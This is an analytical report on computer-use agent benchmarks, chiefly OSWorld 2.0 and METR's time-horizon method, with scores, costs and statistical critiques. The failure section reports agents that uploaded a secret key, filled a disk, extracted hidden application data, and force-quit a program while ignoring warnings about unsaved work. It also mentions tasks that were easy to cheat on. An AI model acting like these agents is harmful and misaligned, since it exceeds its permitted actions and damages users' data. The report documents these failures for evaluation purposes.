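Agents can do many OSWorld tasks by typing commands instead of doing some or all of the clicking. For example, a single command can rename fifty files that a person might click on one by one, and the final state that OSWorld checks is the same either way. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. For another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python programs.

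*Towards Universal Digital Agents*, a blog post from May 2026, reports a direct test of this. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, ran inside the test computers and received the tasks as written, with no special means of controlling the screen.

| Model | Operating the screen (%) | As a coding agent (%) | Coding agent, after audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 71.8 |
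| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 49.9 | 68.5 |

Even without the audit, the coding agents scored about two-thirds as high as the same models did when operating the screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) audited only the coding agents' results. The audit added about 18 points to each agent's score, which would put them close to the human level. It would probably have raised the other scores too, so the real gap is likely to be wider than seven to ten points.

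Whether an agent clicks or types commands makes no difference to an employer if the work gets done, but it helps predict how the agent will do on other software. An agent that scored well by editing files directly may do badly on an expenses site that offers only a web form.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that fits this explanation. People set up a cloud desktop and typed in a task of their own. Two anonymous agents then attempted it on identical machines, and the person watched both recordings, judged whether each agent had succeeded, and chose the better one. The researchers collected 2,201 usable votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. CoAct-1, which combines clicking with code, had beaten Claude Sonnet 4 by 17 points on OSWorld-Verified. In the arena, Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a 52.0% success rate, and CoAct-1 came fifth with 41.8%. CoAct-1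 had only 110 votes, so its exact rate is uncertain, but the reversal is large. The researchers found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or used it badly on users' tasks.

They also divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that did not. UI-TARS-1.5, an earlier version of ByteDance's agent, ranked higher on the similar tasks than on the others. This matches the training experiments, in which agents gained more on familiar software than on unfamiliar websites. These agents all date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model may well depend less on familiarity.

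### Tests on websites and searches for facts

WebArena tests browser agents on copies of websites that the tester hosts, so the sites don't change. Its checkers examine the agent's written answer, the address of the page where it stopped, and the contents of that page. They sometimes reject correct written answers. In one case, an agent correctly listed five recommendations for single books from a forum's top posts, but the checker marked it as a failure. Five of the 23 WebArena failures that Dong and colleagues reviewed were errors of this kind. WorkArena, which checks records inside a business system, had no errors in 24 verdicts. A value in a record is easier to check than a written answer, because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

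The leading developers have mostly stopped reporting WebArena scores, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.2 both leave it out. A more recent result on live websites comes from Browser Use, which makes software for browser agents. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the company's 100 tasks, 12 points more than GPT-5.5, the next best. The tasks include filling in forms, reading downloaded files and combining information from several sites. Model fees for Fable 5 were $580.87, or nearly $6 per task. Fable 5's lead is probably real, although the company used its own harness and, with only 100 tasks, each score could easily be off by several points.

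BrowseComp tests web research with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, so the agent mostly searches and reads. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. These scores are too close to show much about which model is better. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by one point here and by 23 points on AutomationBench, which tests professional work, so finding facts is evidently a small part of what makes an agent useful at work.

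Tests on the open web have another problem, which Dong and colleagues call search-time contamination. The questions and answers may appear online, and an agent that searches well may find them. This could inflate a BrowseComp score even if they were not in the model's training data.

Models still score differently on harder search tests. On one of these, WANDR, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82.1% in November 2026, against 68.7% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

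### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when the best agents were scoring around 80% on the original test. The new version has 108 tasks, and a skilled person needs a median of 1.6 hours per task, about 48 times as long as for the original test. Three-quarters of the tasks involve more than one application or website. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, after learning the relevant software and reading about how people use it. Two other people then completed every task to confirm that it was possible.

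One of the tasks is an expense claim. The employee asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow, and a PDF of the company's rules is already open. The agent has to do the following:

1. Read the rules to find the right account codes and the documents to upload.
2. Find receipts and electronic tickets in the email inbox, and match them to travel charges at the bank.
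3. Recover the employee's personal details from an earlier expense report, because the request does not include them.
4. Notice a new email that arrives while it is working and changes what the claim should contain.
5. Ask the employee about an inconsistency that the documents cannot resolve.
6. Fill in an old-fashioned web form, check everything and submit it.

Step 4 is possible because the testers host all 31 websites themselves, including the email service, the bank and the team chat, and can send messages during the task. For step 5, a language model plays the employee and answers only from a limited set of facts about the task. Only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and only six require it to ask a question.

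Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, such as the correct amount in one field or the right file attached. The strict score counts only tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. These are the main results in *OSWORLD 2.0*, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Strict score (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
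|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72.40 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | $33.60 | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $25.50 | 37,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22.30 | 185,900 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | $2.40 | 70,800 |

The test has 108 tasks, so each one counts for almost a percentage point. Opus 4.8 finished two or three more tasks than Opus 4.7, which could be due to chance, but the gap between either model's score and 80% is too large to be chance.

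Strict scoring is very demanding when a task has 27 checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint independently with probability p would complete the whole task with probability p²⁷. It would complete about 19% of tasks if it passed 94% of checkpoints, and 76% if it passed 99%. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks while earning only 55% of the credit, so its passes were concentrated in some tasks and it fell far short of finishing many others.

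Partial credit is useful if the employee reviews the claim anyway, since a form with 25 of 27 items right may save her most of an hour. Epoch AI charts the strict score, but most developers publish the partial-credit score, which is much higher.

### How the agents failed

According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agents failed mostly because they lost track of the task, and rarely because they couldn't click a button or write code. On the expense claim, an agent read the rules on account codes, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the report, but the report could still have wrong fields or missing documents. Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence but got the daily allowance and the attachments wrong, because it no longer had the exact details when it filled in the form.

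Missed updates caused similar problems. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaces an earlier rule while the agent is working on a request, and another message then changes the budget and the supplier. Agents tended to stick with their first plan. Opus 4.7 missed a colleague's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the new purchases below.

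Agents also guessed or carried on when they should have asked the user. In one task, a visa application lacked evidence of the applicant's finances, and the weaker agents submitted it incomplete even though they could have asked for the document.

The agents seldom reviewed their work. Together, the models spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them, and an agent that noticed a problem did not always change its plan. This may be the most useful finding for developers, since a final check against the instructions would add fairly little work.

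Some failures occurred because these agents see the page through screenshots. On a hotel booking site where an advertisement drifts across the page, the agent correctly identified the ad's close button in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. A person would hardly notice this difficulty. Other failures reflected a lack of professional knowledge. When asked to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, agents produced a plausible part with the wrong dimensions.

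Of the two leading families, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen. Direct editing saved GPT-5.5 a lot of time, but it led to mistakes when the program itself had to produce the result. In one task, the agent was supposed to build an animated transition in presentation software but generated the frames as pictures instead.

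Agents also caused damage that a completion score doesn't measure. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret key stored in it. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. In 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface about a third of the time and extracted hidden data from an application about 14% of the time. Some of this is efficient and harmless. But one agent repeatedly force-quit an office program and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents, and an agent that does this is a poor choice for unsupervised work.

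### Steps, tokens and longer tasks

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores at three different step limits. When the limit increased from 150 to 500 steps, Opus 4.7's score rose from 20.3% to 49.1%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. Most of this difference comes from how many actions each model performs per step. GPT-5.5 performs several and needed 95 steps per task on average. Opus 4.7 performed only one in these runs and needed 318, so the 150-step limit stopped it halfway through.

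When the testers let Opus 4.7 group its actions too, it needed half as many steps. Its partial score stayed at 49%, but its strict score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, or about five more finished tasks. This may be because it ran out of steps less often just before the end.

Raising the step limit from 150 to 500 hardly changed GPT-5.5's strict score, because the model usually treated the task as finished and stopped before reaching the limit.

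Extra thinking also improved partial credit more than completion. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two effort levels. At the higher level, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its strict score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

The benchmark paper concludes that each further point of strict completion takes far more tokens than the last. GPT-5.5 reached 13 to 14% with 37,000 output tokens per task. Going from there to Opus 4.7's score, and then to Opus 4.8's, took about 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task for each extra point. But this compares three models from two companies, so it does not show what would happen if a developer gave one model more tokens. A better model could reach a higher score with fewer tokens.

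Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per attempt and succeeded about one time in five, so each completed task cost roughly $350. GPT-5.5 cost just under $200 per completed task. A person paid $50 an hour would cost $80 for the median task. Using an agent would also require someone to check which attempts had succeeded.

Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the plotted models finished more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a longer task. The number of tasks in each group must be small, however. If the longest group had a dozen, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them 28% of the time. The downward trend is clear, but the true success rate on the longest tasks may be above zero.

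Agents also struggled with many short tasks. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning they earned more than 70% of the credit on average, and 44% were hard, meaning they earned less than 30%. Many of the hard tasks involved moving images or visual checks that a person makes at a glance. Time horizons, which rate an AI by the length of task it can complete, may therefore describe programming better than general computer use.

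### Scores since the release

OSWorld 2.0 scores rose quickly over the following months, but developers have reported them under different rules. An updated release in August 2026 changed some tasks and some of the scoring. Several developers use only the "offline" tasks, which work without an internet connection. These are the main results that Steel.dev lists:

| System | Strict (%) | Partial (%) | Who ran it, and how |
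|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Benchmark's authors, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | Meta, August release |
| Simular Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | Simular |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2 | Google, August release, offline tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6 | OpenAI, August release, offline tasks |
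| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Anthropic, August release with modified tasks and scoring |

Snorkel AI's two results are probably the most trustworthy of the newer ones, because Snorkel, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, did not make the models it tested. It found that Opus 5 finished about 50% more tasks than Opus 4.8 had in the benchmark's original results. On the older OSWorld-Verified, the two models' scores are almost identical (83.4% and 83.5%), as one would expect if that test is saturated.

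The newest scores come from version 2.1 of the test. On its offline tasks, Anthropic reports partial scores of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on the August release, so the change of version or testing set-up added about seven points to the same model's score. The gap between Opus 4.8's 54.8% and Fable 5.2's 89.3% is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. Anthropic published its table before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI describes as better at computer use. Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for that model.

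Anthropic's table doesn't include a strict score for Fable 5.2. Where both scores have been published, systems with partial scores of 67 to 78% had strict scores of 28 to 42%. Extrapolating from those results would give Fable 5.2 a strict score of around 50%, but the two scores are only loosely related and the test has changed, so the real figure could be quite different.

The best agent now completes about a third of the tasks under rules close to the original ones, up from a fifth in June. GPT-5.5 did not get beyond 13 or 14%, but this was a limit of that model, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored twice as high.

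The claim that further progress would require far more tokens looks weaker too. Simular, which also helped to develop the benchmark, reports that its agent costs $15.70 per task. Its strict score is 28.3%, so each completed task costs about $56, less than a sixth of the cost with Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. The companies measured their own products, but the savings are large enough that some of the improvement is almost certainly real.

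Opus 5 earned 68% of the credit but finished only 31% of the tasks, so most of its attempts still ended with something wrong or missing. Agents also score low on other strict tests of office work. Snorkel AI lists a best result of 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra got that score in Codex but only 7.9% in ChatGPT, so the harness can matter as much as a new generation of model.

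Snorkel AI says that leading agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, whatever the step limit. The newer models' scores come without a breakdown by task length, so it is harder to tell whether those models still fail on the longest tasks. Opus 5's reported 31% completion rate across all tasks could reflect improvement on the short ones alone.

Developers have clearly been working on the failures that the benchmark exposed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and takes in new requirements without dropping earlier ones. In Codex, it can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, which should help it recall details such as the daily allowance on an expense claim. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and the model's overall OSWorld score does not show how much each change helped.

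OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks that it had selected because they tend to provoke bad behaviour. All the models used the same harness, without OpenAI's usual protections. GPT-6 Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of how the tasks were selected, the rates should be lower on ordinary tasks. Even so, a company that lets an agent file thousands of claims a month would want to know what kinds of unwanted outcome made up the 2.4%.

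## Task length as a measure of progress

Percentage scores on different tests can't be clearly compared, and an employer can't infer from them how large a job an agent could take on. In March 2025, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

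### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and the longest in the early versions took up to 30 hours. METR times contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

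The contractors get much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they know nothing else about the project. Their times are therefore closer to a new employee's than to an experienced one's. Someone who files an expense claim every month might finish in twenty minutes, while a newcomer might take an hour because they have to find the right account codes. METR's method would rate that task at about an hour.

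METR then runs the AI six times on each task, within a limit on tokens and time. The horizon calculation does not use the AI's working time. When an AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

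Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, an AI would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR chooses the h and b that best fit the AI's results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

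Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm:

log₂ h = c + (release date) / T

The logarithm of the horizon rises by 1 every T days, which doubles the horizon, so T is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The exponential growth is therefore a finding about the models and the tasks, not an assumption of the method.

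### Results up to spring 2026

METR's first results covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and gave a doubling time of about seven months, or growth of 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it revised the task suite and moved to different testing software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these figures for the two versions:

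| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

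The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The trend since 2023 became steeper even though the models had not changed. The original estimates in the last two rows of the table imply that horizons doubled 4.7 times in the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or once every 188 days. The new estimates imply 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its uncertainty range for the newer doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so the difference between the versions is not large compared with the noise.

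The testing software also affected some models' results. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 minutes with the new, while o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Part of these differences is due to chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software.

In both versions, horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar speedup around the time reasoning models appeared. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on programming and other work with checkable answers.

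By spring 2026, the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks rated above eight hours at least some of the time. If an AI sometimes solves nearly every task in the suite, too few harder tasks remain to determine the task length at which its success rate falls below half. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

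### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder.

The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

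The two claims are reasonably consistent. GPT-5's revised horizon was 214 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra came out thirteen months later. Doubling every 3.6 months would raise the horizon to about 43 hours by then, close to a 40-hour week. The 131-day doubling time would raise it to 28 hours, and the original seven-month doubling time to only 13 hours. This check is rough because the 214-minute figure comes from the older suite.

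A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the period since 2024. The difference is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the two estimates cover different tasks and periods, and changing the tasks had already moved the estimate by 20 days in the previous revision. There is also little evidence that progress has continued to accelerate since early 2026.

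Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. On a second task, scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than humans.

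The models also improved at designing evaluations, but nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for that improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task, whereas a researcher has to read every proposed evaluation and may disagree with a colleague about its value. The difficulty of scoring also limits RL, which helps explain why models lag on this work.

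OpenAI's models do less well on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolations from METR's chart far exceed the horizons in OpenAI's and Google's records.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are closer to the reliability that unsupervised work requires. The 50% and 80% horizons together determine the whole curve.

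In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. At 80%, the term (t/h)^b has to equal 0.25, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. Therefore

(25/137)^b = 0.25, which gives b ≈ 0.81.

At 99%, the same term has to equal 1/99, and

t = 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.81) ≈ 0.5 minutes.

GPT-5's curve therefore implies 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute, which might be filling in a single field of the expense claim.

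Toby Ord proposed a different curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with every further h minutes:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting p to 0.99 gives t = 137 × 0.0145, or about two minutes. The two curves agree at 50%, where both use the same horizon, and diverge on either side of it:

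| | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5's 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5's 99% horizon | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon | 36% | 25% |
| Success on tasks ten times as long | 13% | 0.1% |

Ord's curve predicts higher success rates than METR's on short tasks and far lower ones on long tasks. METR's published time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success can't be used to decide which curve is right, because METR read that figure off its own fitted curve.

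METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%. The half-minute and two-minute figures are extrapolations well outside the range where the data are good.

METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability. If the slope is still the same as it was for GPT-5, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about seven hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Under Ord's assumption, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes. Neither 99% horizon is long enough for the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, even before accounting for METR's tasks being mostly programming.

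### What a 50% success rate consists of

A horizon of two hours means that an AI completes two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If the chance of success depended only on the AI and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so task length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI.

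A company can test an agent on its own recurring tasks to find out which ones it does dependably, and use it for those. Many of the agent's failures will recur if it tries the same task again.

The mixture of easy and hard tasks also helps reconcile the two curves. Suppose Ord's assumption holds exactly for each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half thirty minutes. When the tasks last an hour, the agent completes 93% of the easier kind and 25% of the harder kind, an average of 59%. When they last four hours, it completes 76% and 0.4%, an average of 38%. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 12% at four hours. The average success rate falls slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, even though the agent's rate of failure stays constant throughout each task.

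*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tests this with METR's records of individual runs, 24,008 of them in the newer version. It finds no evidence that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works through a task. Ord's model predicts this, but the finding doesn't show that the risk is constant. It also depends on two assumptions, one that connects short tasks to the early parts of long ones, and another that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

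The choice of curve makes little difference when comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a METR-style curve and exponential decay to results on mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons. The choice matters much more to someone who needs a 99% success rate, or who wants to know whether an agent has any real chance of completing a month-long project.

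### Other kinds of work

METR's headline figures are for software tasks with clear instructions. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Kwa and Cheng of METR compared time horizons across domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by applying the method to existing benchmarks. On many reasoning and coding tests, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of an hour or more. On the desktop and browser tests OSWorld and WebArena, the horizon was only about two minutes, although it was growing at a broadly similar rate. Kwa and Cheng suggested that poor tools for operating a screen might be partly responsible.

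Later results are compatible with these estimates. If the computer-use horizon had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 16 minutes by mid-2026. An agent with that horizon would complete about 84% of two-minute tasks and 30% of 45-minute ones, if its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did. Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes two minutes, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. The agreement is partly luck, because these are different models and OSWorld 2.0 has unusually strict scoring. Still, the computer-use horizon seems to have been only minutes long when software horizons had passed ten hours.

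In some fields, human time hardly predicts an AI's success. When METR applied the method to questions about videos, longer tasks were not reliably harder. A person has to watch an hour of film to find one detail, but a model may recognise it as easily as a detail in a short clip. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such cases the fitted curve is nearly flat, so a small improvement in the AI moves the 50% point a long way, and a long horizon means very little.

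METR's first paper also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A project's maintainers may still send back a code change that passes every test.

Horizons are also much shorter when a model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Measuring No CoT Math Time Horizon* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, applied METR's approach to mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the best horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. METR measured the same model at about five hours on software tasks, where it could reason and use tools at length. The subjects differ, and Greenblatt had a language model estimate the human times, so the ratio between the two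 horizons does not measure what reasoning adds. But horizons have grown more slowly when models must answer immediately, which fits the view that much of the recent growth depends on longer written reasoning.

### How well METR knows the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and for long tasks most of these times are estimates. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian counted 29% of tasks in the whole suite as having no usable measurement, typically because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

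The reason is mostly practical. Having four engineers each spend a week on one task means paying for about 160 hours of skilled labour, and some of them will fail. The suite needs dozens of such tasks. The new tasks of November 2026 make the problem worse because they are even longer.

METR's analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

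The doubling time is robust because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and each would still be the same multiple of the one before. The straight line on the logarithmic chart would shift upwards without becoming steeper.

METR's times also leave out people who tried and failed. If two engineers finish a task in three and four hours and a third gives up after eight, the recorded time is about three and a half hours, even though one of the three needed more than eight. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR worries about the opposite error, that its times are too long because its contractors lack the background knowledge people have in their own jobs. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

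An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If so, they would have finished sooner than typical professionals, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this because METR has not released the necessary data.

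*BRIDGE* (2026) reduces the need to time people on each task. It infers a task's difficulty from which models solve it, uses METR's tasks to learn how difficulty relates to human time, and then estimates times for untimed tasks. The paper applies this method to several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GDPval. The method assumes that difficulty relates to human time in the same way for the new tasks, but in the other fields METR has examined, the relation was often different.

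### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the first step is much easier. They used the results of 26 AIs to estimate how difficult each of Time Horizon 1.1's 228 tasks was for AIs, and plotted this against the time humans take. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and used the same curve for every AI.

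The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a 25-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. An AI that improves slightly in this range can therefore quickly raise its time horizon from a few minutes to 15.

They tested the spline by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting success on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test. The spline beat their version of METR's curve on all 12 accuracy measures. It improved predictions mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and moved some of those models' horizons outside METR's published confidence intervals. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

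The reanalysis therefore leaves the recent trend intact, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth, but it weakens comparisons between periods. A company whose model went from 4 to 15 minutes in 2024 made less progress than the chart suggested, and part of any apparent change of pace around then may come from the flat stretch. The curve also may not stay straight for tasks longer than a day. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise quickly without much improvement in the models, and a steep one would make progress appear to plateau.

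Their method also gives each AI a general ability score, calculated without using task lengths. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the method's improved horizons do. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a less accurate guide to how long a task an AI can do.

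### Whether very long tasks exist

Task length is also difficult to define. METR considers a task long only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, is a long task.

Cotra doubts that many tasks of several months are impossible to divide into shorter ones. Someone fixing one failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, so giving each line to a different person wouldn't work. But a month-long software project usually benefits from a written plan and a division of labour. If most large projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces.

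She thinks this would probably not work fully, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. It could still work for many software projects, because AI agents can write far more documentation and keep far more records than human teams put up with. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need. A task that a hundred people could finish in a week would then count as a week long, even if one person would need two years.

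Reliability complicates this hope. If a project has 50 pieces and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, the chance that all 50 succeed at the first attempt is about one in 70,000. The plan depends on noticing which pieces have failed and redoing them, which is easy only when there are good tests.

### Cheating

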